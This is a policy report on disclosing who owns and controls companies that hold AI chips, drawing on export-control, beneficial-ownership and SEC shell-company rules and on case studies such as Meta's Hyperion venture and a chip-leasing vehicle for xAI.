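Once the rule is in force, exporters will have to investigate who owns their foreign customers. Searching for a customer's name in the government's combined screening list will no longer be enough, because that list won't include companies restricted only through their owners. BIS describes this investigation as an affirmative duty, and liability is strict, so BIS can penalize an exporter who didn't know about the ownership. An exporter who knows that an Entity List company holds a stake, but not how large it is, must find out, obtain a license or find an exception that applies.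 The license application must describe the exporter's efforts to determine the size of the stake and explain why they failed. BIS estimates that its main change to the Entity List will produce about 170 additional license applications a year, so most of the cost would probably come from ownership research that never leads to an application.

The rule has two limits that matter for AI chips. It covers only foreign companies, so it would not apply to Aivres, the California server maker, however large its Chinese parent's stake. It also counts ownership, not control, so if an Entity List company holds 40 percent of a data center business and appoints most of its directors, the restrictions do not automatically extend to that business. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors only as a warning sign that calls for further checks.

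The rule also extends restrictions only from owner to subsidiary. Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary that BIS listed along with Megaspeed, would pass its restrictions on to foreign companies it owned, but not to Alibaba or Alibaba's other subsidiaries. The rule does not count loans either, so Apex's loan to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, would not by itself bring Speedmatrix under the restrictions.

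### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

US chip controls also use a test based on where a company is headquartered rather than on an ownership percentage. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its license requirement for advanced chips to companies outside China that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This test covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company that has never been on the Entity List, a subsidiary the Affiliates Rule would not cover.

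The headquarters test also has weaknesses. Because an ultimate parent is a company, the test can miss a Chinese investor who personally owns all the shares of a company incorporated and headquartered in Singapore. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Malaysian company may have no obvious parent. Owners can also move a company's headquarters more easily than they can change who benefits from its business. A form that records the ultimate parent should therefore also record any person who owns or controls it, and why that company counts as the ultimate parent.

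### Control without shares

Control is the ability to decide what a company does, and a party can have it without owning any shares. In the earlier example, an SPV leases its chips to an operator. An agreement among the SPV's shareholders could let an investor with 10 percent of the shares appoint three of its five directors, who would then choose the next tenant. Another investor might be able to veto a tenant but not choose one. Vetoes often cover new borrowing, the annual budget and the sale of major assets. A veto over tenants would matter a great deal for liability after an accident, because its holder could have stopped the lease.

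Contracts can transfer even more power. Most of the money in an investment fund typically comes from limited partners, who have little say in its decisions. The manager decides what to buy but may have put in very little, so a form that ranked the fund's owners by contribution could list the manager last. A management contract can also put a company that owns no shares in charge of a data center's daily operations.

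Lenders usually have limited influence while the borrower pays. Loan conditions may bar the SPV from selling chips or changing tenants without the lender's consent. If the SPV stops paying, a lender with the chips as security can seize and sell them. A lender with a pledge over the shares has a kind of conditional ownership, because it may then be able to take over the company.

Dependence on a single supplier or customer can have a similar effect. If the reseller in the earlier example can get chips from only one company, that supplier can influence which customers the reseller serves by threatening to stop deliveries. A customer that rents all of the reseller's capacity has similar power when its contract is about to end and the reseller needs it to renew. Neither relationship proves control on its own, because the reseller may have other options. Control is more likely when the customer's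 contract ends soon and covers a large share of the reseller's capacity.

### Meta's Hyperion venture

Vehicles that finance data centers often combine several of these arrangements. Meta is building a campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana, through a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Meta (2025) announced in October that the funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent, and that each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs. That sum covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not servers, so the venture will own the buildings but probably not the chips.

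Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction and received about $3 billion from the venture. Much of the remaining money is debt. The venture issued bonds under the name Beignet and sold them privately to investors including the asset manager PIMCO, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025). Invest24, which reproduces a press report, puts the total at more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. If those figures are right, bondholders supplied over 90 percent of the money but would not appear on a list of shareholders.

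Beignet will own another company in the chain, Laidley, which will own the campus, according to notes on a credit rating report by findvalue23, in *Study*. If Beignet owns all of Laidley, multiplying the stakes gives Blue Owl's funds 80 percent of the campus and Meta 20 percent. A form with a 25 percent threshold would then name the funds but not Meta.

Meta nevertheless manages construction and the property, and it will lease every facility on the campus. The leases begin in 2029 and run for four years, with options to extend them to a total of 20. Meta has committed about $12.3 billion for the initial terms. It has also given the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the difference, up to a cap. The agreed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

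US accounting rules have their own test for who controls a variable interest entity, which is roughly a company whose shareholders lack the usual powers of owners or have put in too little money to carry its risks. A party is the entity's "primary beneficiary" if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and is exposed to potentially significant gains or losses. The primary beneficiary must consolidate the entity, meaning that it includes the entity's assets and debts in its own accounts.

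Meta is exposed to the venture's losses. At the end of March 2026, it put its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, about 1.7 times the estimated cost of the whole project. That figure is the sum of its investment so far, the leases, the money it still has to contribute and the full guarantee, though Meta considers a payment under the guarantee unlikely.

But Meta concluded that it lacks the power, because it does not direct the decisions that it says most affect the venture's results, which are finding later tenants and selling parts of the campus. It therefore leaves the venture's assets and debts out of its own accounts. IFR, a capital markets publication, argues that investors should read this conclusion in light of how auditors flag difficult judgments, which are often borderline.

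Even if the accounting is correct, it concerns only the property. The value of a campus to its investors over 20 years may well depend mostly on who rents it after Meta, but Meta, as the tenant, decides what runs on the computers in 2030. A regulator who relied on either the shareholder list or the accounting conclusion would send the wrong company an order to stop a training run.

### A vehicle that owns xAI's chips

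VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that buys AI chips and leases them to SpaceX. *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary by the investment firm Apollo, describes its terms. Valor Equity Partners, a venture capital firm, manages the fund behind the SPV. The SPV had $5.4 billion to spend on chips. Lenders led by Apollo provided $3.5 billion of this as debt, or about 65 percent, and investors led by Valor provided the other $1.9 billion as equity.

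The lease lasts five years and is "triple net", so the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. SpaceX has guaranteed the lease since acquiring xAI in February 2026. The notes pay 7.375 percent interest, or about $258 million a year on the full amount, and fall due in February 2031, roughly when the lease ends. If the vehicle fails to pay, the lenders have first claim on the collateral. They are therefore relying mainly on SpaceX's promise to pay rent, with the chips as a fallback that will be five years old when the notes fall due.

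Apollo (2026) had announced a financing with the same totals in January, for chips including Nvidia's GB200. That financing was probably for a separate vehicle, because Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips* describes the early 2026 loan as Apollo's second to a company that leases chips to xAI, after one in November. Nvidia is a limited partner in the Valor fund, so it has money in a fund that buys its chips, but a limited partner normally has little control over what the fund does with them.

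Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, also sits on the board of its tenant, SpaceX. SpaceX's stock market filing disclosed more than $20 billion of lease obligations to Valor, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. A list of large shareholders could omit Gracias's board seat, just as it could omit Li Qiang's two chairmanships.

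Accountants reached a different conclusion about some of these leases than Meta did about Hyperion. Fortune (2026) reports that an xAI subsidiary sold chips to Valor and leased them back. The deal would count as a sale only if Valor gained control of the chips, but under its terms the subsidiary kept control. SpaceX therefore recorded about $9 billion as debt owed to Valor, as if it had borrowed the money against the chips. Fortune infers that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, insisted on this treatment. VCI Asset Holdings 2 may not be part of these deals, since Apollo's summary describes it as buying chips directly from the manufacturer.

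The two conclusions also rest on different tests. Meta asked whether it controlled a company, while SpaceX had to determine whether its subsidiary had given up control of particular machines.

| | Hyperion venture | VCI Asset Holdings 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Buildings, power and cooling | AI chips |
| Owners by equity | Blue Owl's funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | Investors led by Valor |
| Lenders | Bond investors, including PIMCO and BlackRock | A group led by Apollo |
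| Primary beneficiary under the variable-interest test | Not Meta, by Meta's own assessment | Unclear |
| Guarantor | Meta, for the value of the campus | SpaceX, for the lease |
| Who schedules the chips | Meta, once the leases begin | SpaceX, or a customer that rents from it |

The variable-interest test is hard for outsiders to apply to the chip vehicle. SpaceX's guarantee exposes it to losses, but Valor probably decides what happens to the chips when the lease ends. Valor has the power if resale is the key activity, but SpaceX is more likely to have it if the key activity is keeping the chips running and earning money during their five best years.

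The last row can also change while ownership stays the same. Anthropic's contract to rent compute from SpaceX runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It is not known whether the rented machines include chips that belong to Valor's vehicles. If they do, Anthropic decides what runs on chips that Valor's investors own, Apollo's clients financed and SpaceX leases.

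### Control facts a compute disclosure needs

A list of shareholders above 25 percent would probably name Blue Owl's funds for Hyperion and Valor's fund for the chip vehicle. Both are financial investors, and neither trains AI models there. To identify the parties that matter for compute, a disclosure also has to cover:

- who can decide what runs on the chips, for what share of capacity and until what date, including any customer that rents from the tenant
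- who can renew or end the lease, and who chooses the next tenant
- who guarantees the rent or the value of the assets
- which lenders hold security, and what they can take over after a default
- who appoints the directors or the manager, and which decisions others can veto
- which directors or managers also serve at the tenant, the main lender or the main supplier

The right to schedule the chips matters most for safety rules, because the company that holds it can start or stop a training run. Disclosures of this right need to include its end date, since a four-year lease is little guide to who will use a building in its tenth year. Default rights and the right to choose the next tenant matter more for export control, because they determine where the chips could go if the first tenant leaves. The guarantor matters for liability, because it may be the only party with enough money to pay.

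The form should ask about specific rights instead of asking who "controls" the company. Meta could honestly answer that it does not control the Hyperion venture, although it will control the computing there, and SpaceX's subsidiary could honestly say that it kept control of chips it had formally sold. Asking who may schedule the chips until 2029 avoids the accounting dispute.

A regulator needs the name of each party that holds a right under a lease or loan, what the right allows and when it expires. Companies will object that these agreements are commercially sensitive. That is a fair objection to disclosing prices, but the regulator doesn't need figures such as Meta's initial rent commitment of $12.3 billion or the 7.375 percent interest rate on Apollo's notes. Lenders already demand most of the information the regulator does need before lending, so the borrower would rarely have to collect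 it from scratch.

The lease shows who controls the compute today, but the form should still list shareholders because that helps show who might control it later. If Meta does not renew its lease in 2033, the venture can look for another tenant, and Blue Owl's 80 percent stake will matter much more. If SpaceX stops paying, Valor or the lenders may have to decide who gets the chips.

Vehicles like these will probably become more common. NVIDIA has announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure over time. That would be enough to fund more than 90 vehicles the size of VCI Asset Holdings 2.

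### When no natural person qualifies

Sometimes no one meets the definition of a beneficial owner, although the rules assume that every ownership chain ends with a person. If five unrelated people each own 20 percent of a chip-leasing company, none of them meets a 25 percent threshold. The same happens with a large fund in which hundreds of pension schemes hold small stakes. In such cases, international standards against money laundering have banks identify a senior manager instead. This gives officials someone to contact, but the manager may be an employee who could soon be replaced. A form should therefore show whether a person is listed as an owner, as a controller or only because no one qualified as either.

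Circular ownership can also hide the owner. The Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, describes a man called John who sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other, and no person appears in the ownership chain. John probably still controls both, because he manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts.

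Suppose John keeps 10 percent of A, B owns the other 90 percent, and A owns all of B. The Treasury's method detects no chain of ownership, because 10 percent is too little to start one. Simple multiplication gives John 10 percent of each company. But B's stake in A ultimately belongs to whoever owns A, so John's true share of A, written *a*, has to satisfy the equation *a* = 0.1 + 0.9*a*. The solution is *a* = 1, or 100 percent, as expected, since he is the only outside owner. If he gives up his last 10 percent, the equation becomes *a* = *a*, which any number satisfies. Percentages then can't identify an owner, so officials have to look at who runs the companies.

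AI could lead to companies that have no such person. The Tax Justice Network considers four situations. In two of them, a human remains in control and uses AI to invent false identities or to register companies in bulk. Registries already face similar problems with people who lend their names and with ready-made companies for sale. In the two harder situations, a human registers a company but leaves all its decisions to an AI system, or the system both registers and runs the company. A founder who only paid for the software might have no real influence over the company, and someone who asked an AI system to make money might not even own the company it created.

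The group proposes widening the definition to also include anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already counts the right to receive dividends. The wider definition would often work, since people who set such systems running usually want the income. But it could cover too many people at a venture like Hyperion, where bondholders, investors and Meta all benefit. It could also cover no one at an AI-run company that spent all its income on more computing power, because there would be no dividends to trace.

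Andres Knobel, who leads the group's research on beneficial ownership, proposes a different safeguard in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He would require at least one human to take part in every company and accept liability for it. That person might have to live in the country and prove their identity in person, both when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Without the second check, an AI system could buy an existing company. Knobel calls his article exploratory and the scenario hypothetical. He suspects that "humanless" companies may already exist but gives no example.

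For compute, the risk is probably greater among companies that rent chips than among those that own them. A company that owns 20,000 chips needs a building, a power supply and people to repair the machines, so somebody on site can switch them off, whereas a company that rents capacity online needs only an account and a means of payment. An injured party could sue Knobel's liable human, but that human might have no access to the account and not know how to stop what was running. A compute disclosure would need to name someone who could stop it, either at the company or at the provider that rents it the chips.

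## Defining dormancy and deciding which history to disclose

A disclosure rule that covers a company's past has to specify which facts to report and how far back to go. Inactivity is the hardest of these facts to define. British and American law contain at least three definitions of an inactive company, written to reduce paperwork, to fight money laundering and to prevent stock fraud. They differ on when a company stops being inactive, the point at which a regulator would most want it to report.

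Suppose a company founded in 2018 imported tiles until the end of 2022 and then did nothing for three years. On 2 February 2026 a new owner buys all its shares, and a week later the company changes its name. On 2 March it signs a five-year lease for 5,000 AI chips, with no payment due until delivery. On 16 March the owner deposits $20 million in the company's bank account, and on 1 June the chips arrive. To compare the definitions, assume that each applies to the company in turn.

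### The UK's dormant company

Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 1169* (2006), a company is dormant during any period in which it has no "significant accounting transaction", meaning one it must enter in its accounting records. The section sets no minimum period and no conditions about owners or assets. A few payments do not count: the founders' payment for their first shares, penalties for late accounts, and fees to the registrar for changing the company's name, re-registering it or filing its annual confirmation statement.

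The tile importer therefore stays dormant when the new owner buys the shares, because the money goes to the old owner and never enters the company's books. It also stays dormant when it changes its name, because the law disregards the fee. Both are among the changes that would most interest a chip regulator. Whether signing the lease ends the dormancy is debatable, because no money has moved. The $20 million payment on 16 March clearly ends it, but so would a few pence of bank interest, according to *When can a Company be deemed as a Dormant Company?*, a guide by the accountancy firm AccoTax.

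These results make sense for a definition that mainly spares companies with nothing to report from preparing full accounts. Dormant companies must still file simple accounts and a confirmation statement, and the tax authority separately tests whether a company carries on any business activity. But the accounting definition would be a poor trigger for a compute rule. Because it has no condition about assets, a company that bought chips one year and let an affiliate pay all the running costs the next could arguably be dormant while its chips were training a model.

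### The inactive entity of the Corporate Transparency Act

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The Treasury has since exempted every company formed in the United States, but an older exemption for inactive entities remains in the regulation. According to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a company qualifies only if it meets all six of these conditions:

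- it existed on or before 1 January 2020
- it is not engaged in active business
- no foreign person owns any part of it, directly or indirectly
- its ownership has not changed in the past twelve months
- it has not sent or received funds of more than $1,000 in the past twelve months, either directly or through an account in which it or an affiliate had an interest
- it holds no assets of any kind, in the United States or abroad, including shares in other companies

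If the tile importer's old owner was American and had emptied the company's bank account, the company met these conditions until 2 February, when the sale of its shares ended the exemption. That was a month before it signed the lease and four months before the chips arrived. Even if the new owner had done nothing more, the company could not have qualified again for a year.

On age, the Act itself (U.S. Code, 2020) requires only that the company has existed for more than a year, so a company formed in 2021 and idle ever since could meet the Act's conditions but never the regulation's. Rutledge and Keatinge (2025), two business lawyers, presume in their law journal article *The CTA's "Inactive Entity" Exemption and Irrevocable Dissolution* that FinCEN counted back one year from the Act's effective date. They point out that Congress let the Treasury add exemptions but did not let it narrow the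 ones in the Act.

Rutledge and Keatinge also consider the exemption almost entirely unworkable for companies that are closing down. If the conditions are read literally, even $50 left in a bank account is an asset. But this strictness makes the conditions useful for detecting when a dormant company becomes active, because a company can hardly prepare to acquire chips without breaching one of them. The Act also used them this way, requiring a company that stopped meeting them to report its owners, within thirty days according to Rutledge and Keatinge.

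Even dissolved companies can be revived. US states dissolve companies that neglect routine duties such as filing an annual report, but the company continues to exist while it winds up its affairs and can often apply for reinstatement. Indiana and Georgia allow this for five years. Kentucky, Delaware and Illinois set no time limit, though Kentucky requires the company to declare that it has taken no steps to wind up. A buyer could therefore revive a company that a state dissolved in 2014 and truthfully give its formation date as 2005.

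### The shell company of US securities law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, defined shell companies in *Use of Form S-8, Form 8-K, and Form 20-F by Shell Companies* (2005). The definition covers companies that file reports with the SEC and have no or nominal operations. Their assets must also be nominal, consist only of cash, or consist of cash and nominal other assets. Assets are measured from the balance sheet under US accounting rules on the day of the test.

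A shell company can hold any amount of cash, so the tile importer is still a shell with $20 million in the bank. It probably remains one after signing the lease, because under US accounting rules a lease goes on the balance sheet only when the property becomes available for use. That happens on 1 June, when the company gains an asset worth far more than a nominal amount. It stops being a shell that day, even if it has no customers or staff. The SEC notes that acquiring more than nominal assets other than cash can end shell status by itself, so a company that owned $100 million of unused chips would not be a shell either.

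| Event in 2026 | Dormant in the UK? | Inactive under the US regulation? | Shell under the SEC's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February: new owner buys the shares | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 February: company changes its name | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 March: company signs the chip lease | Debatable | No | Probably |
| 16 March: owner pays in $20 million | No | No | Probably |
| 1 June: chips arrive | No | No | No |

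The three definitions date the end of the company's dormancy up to four months apart. For compute, the sale of the shares is the most useful early signal and the lease is the most useful trigger for a full filing, because both come before the chips arrive. The SEC's definition depends on the chips, the asset that matters most, but the company's status under it changes only once they are in place.

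Several commenters asked the SEC to define "nominal", some of them with a figure. The SEC refused because a figure would be easier to evade. It had seen promoters put assets into an empty company to escape an earlier rule and take them back after a merger, and it announced that it would treat such assets as nominal. Someone could similarly lend a few hundred chips to an empty company to make it look like an operating business. A disclosure should therefore include who can take the chips back and when, although chips also go back to their owner at the end of an ordinary lease.

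The SEC has used fixed limits elsewhere. CustomsMobile's *Financial statements of an inactive registrant* reproduces a rule that lets inactive companies file unaudited accounts if their receipts and spending are each at most $100,000 a year. Companies can't use this exemption after a material change in the business, such as a major purchase of industrial plants. A fixed limit is less risky for compute than for cash. At $35,000 per chip, $100,000 buys two, so someone who wanted 20,000 chips would need 10,000 companies to stay under the limit. The limit would have to be set in chips instead of dollars, since a lease like the tile importer's may require no payment for months.

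### The SEC's four-day rule

The same 2005 rules are the closest precedent for requiring disclosure when an inactive company becomes active again. They responded to two kinds of abuse. One involved Form S-8, a short form for issuing shares to employees that takes effect as soon as the company files it. Shell companies rarely have employees, but some used the form to issue shares to supposed consultants, who resold them to the public. Buyers never received the information that a normal share offering requires.

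The other abuse involved reverse mergers, in which a private business merges into a shell that already files public reports. The private owners take control of the combined company, which becomes publicly traded without going through the usual registration. Under the old rules, such a company could have an extra 71 days to file financial statements, during which investors could trade shares in a business whose accounts they had never seen.

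When a company stops being a shell, the SEC now requires it to file the same information as if it were registering its securities for the first time, including audited accounts and descriptions of the business, its managers and its large shareholders. The filing is due within four business days of completing the transaction that ended its shell status. The company must then wait 60 days before it can use Form S-8. Shells must also tick a box on the cover of their periodic reports, so officials and investors can identify them before any such transaction.

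Four of the roughly 30 comment letters objected that four days was too short, and two suggested a compromise of 15 to 45 days. The SEC answered that shell companies and their lawyers control the timing, so they can finish the paperwork before they complete the deal. The same reasoning applies to a company that leases chips, which can choose when to sign. But a deadline that runs from the end of shell status would come too late for export control. The tile importer's filing would be due on 5 June, four days after the chips arrived. Dutch law has a better order for a few very old bodies, such as guilds. They are exempt from reporting their owners but must enter the company register before they engage in commercial activity, according to *Coverage of corporate vehicles in beneficial ownership disclosure regimes*, a guide by Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership transparency.

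The SEC also tightened its wording. Its 2004 proposal, *Use of Form S-8 and Form 8-K by Shell Companies*, required a shell's assets to be either nominal or solely cash. A company with $20 million in cash and an old desk could have argued that its assets were neither. The final version, which the SEC presented as a clarification, covers cash together with nominal other assets.

Nobody can observe the schemes that promoters abandoned, so it is hard to establish how much fraud the 2005 rules prevented. Later measures suggest that regulators did not consider disclosure sufficient. According to Securities Law Blog, investors who want to resell a former shell's shares under Rule 144, a common exemption, must wait until a year after the full filing. In 2011, after accounting scandals at Chinese companies that had entered US markets through reverse mergers, the main stock exchanges began requiring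 such companies to trade elsewhere for a year before listing. A waiting period gives outsiders time to check a filing.

In May 2012 the SEC suspended trading in 379 dormant companies on a single day, and it suspended several hundred more over the next three years. It feared that fraudsters would take over abandoned shells, talk up the shares and sell them. The four-day rule could not prevent this, because a shell has to make the filing only when it completes a merger or acquires a business. After a suspension, brokers generally need current information about a company before they can quote its shares again, and a dormant company can rarely provide it. The suspensions therefore made the shells much less useful to fraudsters before anyone bought them.

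### Companies sold by age

Some firms register companies, leave them unused and sell them years later as "shelf companies". Buyers have lawful reasons to want one, such as saving time on registration. An older company may also look more reliable to a bank, a landlord or a customer that requires several years in business. The tile importer once had real customers, so it is not quite a shelf company, but its age offers the same advantage.

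In 2018, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, examined 106 cases of hidden ownership. They distinguished shelf companies from ordinary shell companies because shelf companies stay dormant for a long time before anyone uses them. Investigators chose the cases because owners had concealed themselves, so the study can show how people misuse shelf companies but not how often.

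A supplier that sells only to companies at least three years old gives a smuggler a reason to buy an older one. If the supplier asks for three years of accounts showing sales to real customers, the smuggler has to buy an operating business or forge the accounts, and both are harder.

### Warning signs based on dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security has long told exporters to be wary of customers with little or no business background. It also warns about products that do not fit the buyer's line of business, such as sophisticated computers ordered by a small bakery. A whisky importer that leases AI servers, as Agencia Comercial Spirits planned to do, closely resembles that example. An exporter who sees these signs may still make the sale, but must ask further questions first.

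US officials began to use formation dates more precisely after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In 2023 the Bureau and FinCEN jointly told banks to watch for new customers that traded in certain sensitive goods, were based outside the countries cooperating on sanctions and were formed after the invasion. They also told them to watch for existing customers that first received these goods after the invasion. This second sign would catch an old company that had changed its business, which a formation date alone would miss.

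The comparable date for AI chips is 7 October 2022, when the United States introduced its first broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China. A test that flags companies formed after that date would catch RiCloud AI but not Megaspeed, which dates from 2015. A test that flags companies that first bought advanced chips after it would probably catch Megaspeed too.

But both tests work less well for chips than they did for Russia. In the spring of 2022, there were few innocent reasons for many new companies outside the sanctioning countries to start trading in sensitive electronics. The AI data center boom, however, began within months of the chip controls that created the incentive to smuggle, and it gave thousands of honest investors a reason to form companies and buy chips for the first time.

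### Seven facts about a holder's past

The definitions and cases suggest seven historical facts that a company holding large training compute could report. Each can reveal something the others do not, and each has an obvious gap.

| Fact | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formation date | A company created for one deal, or soon after a new export control | An old company with new owners, or a dissolved company that a state has reinstated |
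| Former names | A link to a group on the Entity List | An owner who starts a new company instead of renaming the old one |
| Former business | A sudden move into chips from an unrelated trade | A new company with no earlier business, or a vague entry such as "technology services" |
| Ownership changes | A sale shortly before the first chip order | Control through loans, leases or management contracts |
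| Periods of inactivity | Age without experience | A company that sends a few small invoices to look active |
| Source of funds | The lender, investor or customer behind a purchase the company could not afford alone | Where that party got the money |
| Date of first chip acquisition | When the company's record in computing really began | Chips that an affiliate acquired earlier |

The intervals between these dates are often more informative than the dates themselves. The tile importer had done no business for three years when it signed a lease for 5,000 chips, 28 days after it changed owners. Its 2018 founding date is reassuring and a change of owner is ordinary, but the timing would make a compute seller want to know why the new owner bought this company instead of registering one. There may be a good reason, such as a tax loss from the tile trade that the owner hopes to use.

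The wording of each item also matters. Companies should report the date of any reinstatement alongside the formation date. Ownership changes should cover every link in the chain, because someone can buy Swiftdata, Megaspeed's parent, without changing Megaspeed's own list of shareholders. "Acquisition" should include signing a lease or a long rental contract, and the date reported should be the date of signing. Otherwise, a company that only rents would have no date to report, and a company that leases would report only after delivery.

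None of the three legal definitions is suitable for reporting inactivity. A UK company can interrupt its dormancy with a bank interest payment, a US company loses its inactive status by keeping $50, and a company can hold $20 million and still be a shell under the SEC's definition. A more practical rule would have companies report every period of at least twelve months in which they had no employees and no sales to unrelated customers, so invoices between affiliates would not count as activity. A company could still arrange a token sale to an outsider each year, but it would need a cooperative customer and accounts that matched the sale.

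The source of funds is probably the most valuable item to disclose, and also the most intrusive. Megaspeed's list of shareholders, for example, did not include its lenders. A requirement to name anyone who supplied at least a tenth of the purchase price, whether as a lender, an investor or a customer paying in advance, would have revealed Apex Enterprise Solutions if its loan was that large. Many of the answers would be uninteresting bank loans, but each would take only a line to report.

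Any rule on corporate history also needs a look-back period. New York's law for AI developers uses five years, but the starting point matters as much as the length. If the five years run back from each filing, later filings will omit older history. A filing by Megaspeed in 2026 would include its old name, 7Road International, but one in 2029 would not. Counting back from the first chip acquisition would keep the same years in every filing. Former names need no time limit, since few companies have had more than two or three.

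A regulator also has to keep the information it collects. The U.S. Code requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a reporting company terminates. Keeping records that long would help with liability claims that arise after the developer or chip owner has closed.

### Why youth alone is a weak signal

The main objection to collecting formation dates is that most lawful data center vehicles are also new and empty, because investors usually create a special purpose vehicle (SPV) for each project. If officials treat new companies as suspicious, they will flag most of the industry and learn to ignore the flags.

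The usual reply is that a company's age should count only in combination with something else, such as a parent or customer that the company can't explain. Suppose 20 of 1,000 compute holders divert chips. Of the 980 honest holders, 600 are new, as are 12 of the 20 that divert. Whatever their age, one in twenty honest holders and three in four of those that divert can't satisfactorily explain their parent or main customer.

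| Test | Honest holders flagged | Diverting holders flagged | Share of flagged holders that divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| New, with an unexplained parent or customer | 30 | 9 | 23% |
| Any age, with an unexplained parent or customer | 49 | 15 | 23% |

Combining the two tests reduces the number of false alarms from 600 to 30. But age contributes nothing to this improvement, because dropping it, as in the last row, catches six more diverting holders without making the flags less accurate. Age would help only if diversion were more common among new companies, or if old companies often had innocent gaps in their explanations. Nobody has published the data to check either. Until someone does, officials would do better to use the formation date to choose their questions than to decide whom to suspect. They could ask a new company who created it and why, and an old one who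 owned it before and what it did.

An explanation should consist of facts that a third party can confirm. A vehicle like the Hyperion venture can name its investors, its tenant and the campus it was set up to own, and the investors and tenant have businesses large enough to explain their roles. The tile importer would need to identify a customer for 5,000 chips and the source of its $20 million. If a company names another empty company as its parent, it has not yet explained anything, and the parent needs to be explained in the same way.

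The SEC faced a similar problem with its shell rules. It excluded asset-backed issuers, which exist to hold loans or similar assets for investors, from the definition of a shell. It also set lighter requirements for shells that an operating company creates solely for a merger or a move to another state, provided that no other shell takes part in the merger. A compute rule could let an SPV file a short form if a company with an established business created it to finance identified chips for a named tenant. The tile importer would not qualify, because its new owner bought it from someone else instead of creating it.

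Size would be a worse basis for an exemption. The Corporate Transparency Act exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in receipts and a physical US office. Open Ownership doubts that such companies are low-risk and points to laundering cases that involved large companies elsewhere. Megaspeed's revenue of $294.3 million in 2024 was far above the receipts threshold.

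Even an SPV that qualifies for the short form should file something. Open Ownership recommends that exempt companies identify themselves and declare the basis for their exemption. It describes how registrations of Scottish limited partnerships doubled between 2015 and 2016, as the UK opened an ownership register that left them out. The government brought them into the register in June 2017, and by the end of that year registrations were 80 percent below their level at the end of 2015. Press reports about money laundering through the partnerships may explain part of the fall, but the timing suggests that many founders had chosen them to avoid disclosure. If chip SPVs did not have to file, smugglers would have the same reason to use them.

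## Why disclosure rules built for money do not fit compute

A bank that collects a form naming a company's owners also holds the company's money, records its payments, reports suspicious ones and can block the account. Governments can require the same form from companies that hold AI chips, but most of the bank's other functions have no counterpart in computing.

Heim and colleagues cite money-laundering rules as a precedent for regulating AI through compute providers, as well as airlines' duty to check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. These precedents show that governments can make private companies keep records and check customers, but not that anyone can follow compute the way investigators follow money.

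### How investigators follow a payment

Suppose a company sends $10 million from a bank in New York to a supplier's account in Singapore. US financial law gives investigators several ways to follow it:

- The company's account has to contain the $10 million beforehand, and the supplier's account grows by the same amount.
- The New York bank had to establish who the company was when it opened the account and, as a rule, who owned 25 percent or more of it.
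- For transfers of $3,000 or more, the sender's name and account number travel with the payment, and the banks keep the record for five years.
- A bank that suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more must report it to FinCEN, usually within 30 days and without telling the customer.
- A court or a sanctions order can block whatever is left in the account and often whatever the money has bought.

Bank records can be checked against each other. If someone deletes the record of a transfer, the balances at the two banks no longer add up, and an auditor can see that a payment is missing.

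### Chip-hours leave no balance

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, the usual unit for renting compute. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example of five companies and one training run produce 480,000 chip-hours a day. The operator can't store unused chip-hours, and the developer uses up the rest as it receives them. An inspector who visits in 2028 can count the chips but can't tell from them what they computed in 2026. Usage logs are the main record, and if someone deletes a week of them, there are no opening and closing balances to reveal the gap, as there would be for a bank account.

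The trained model is a poor substitute for those logs. It is a file of numbers called parameters, and its size depends on how many there are and how precisely the developer stores them. Training the same model on ten times as much text takes about ten times the computation but produces a file of the same size. An outsider could only roughly estimate the compute by testing the model's abilities, because better training methods achieve the same results with less.

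The balance on prepaid cloud credits is in dollars. A customer with $1 million of credits could spend them on training a model, storing photographs or hosting email.

### Compute providers are not banks

The US Bank Secrecy Act's definition of "financial institution" covers casinos, pawnbrokers, travel agencies and car dealers as well as banks, but not cloud companies. The Treasury can add businesses that do similar work, or whose cash transactions are especially useful to investigators. Neither description fits a company that rents out chips and is paid by bank transfer, so Congress would probably have to change the law to give compute providers the same duties as banks.

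Identifying customers works in banking partly because a customer that one bank turns away has to try another bank that must also identify its customers. A developer that a large cloud company turns away might find a small reseller that asks only for an email address and a means of payment. The reseller's bank has to identify the reseller, but has little reason to ask who uses the machines.

### Access can move while the chips stay put

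A company can give someone else access to its chips by sharing a password, whereas a payment moves from one account to another. The reseller in the example could rent its capacity to a second reseller, which could rent it to a third, and the operator would see the same machines running under the same account throughout. Each company would pay the one before it, but an invoice for "cloud services" doesn't identify the machines or the person using them.

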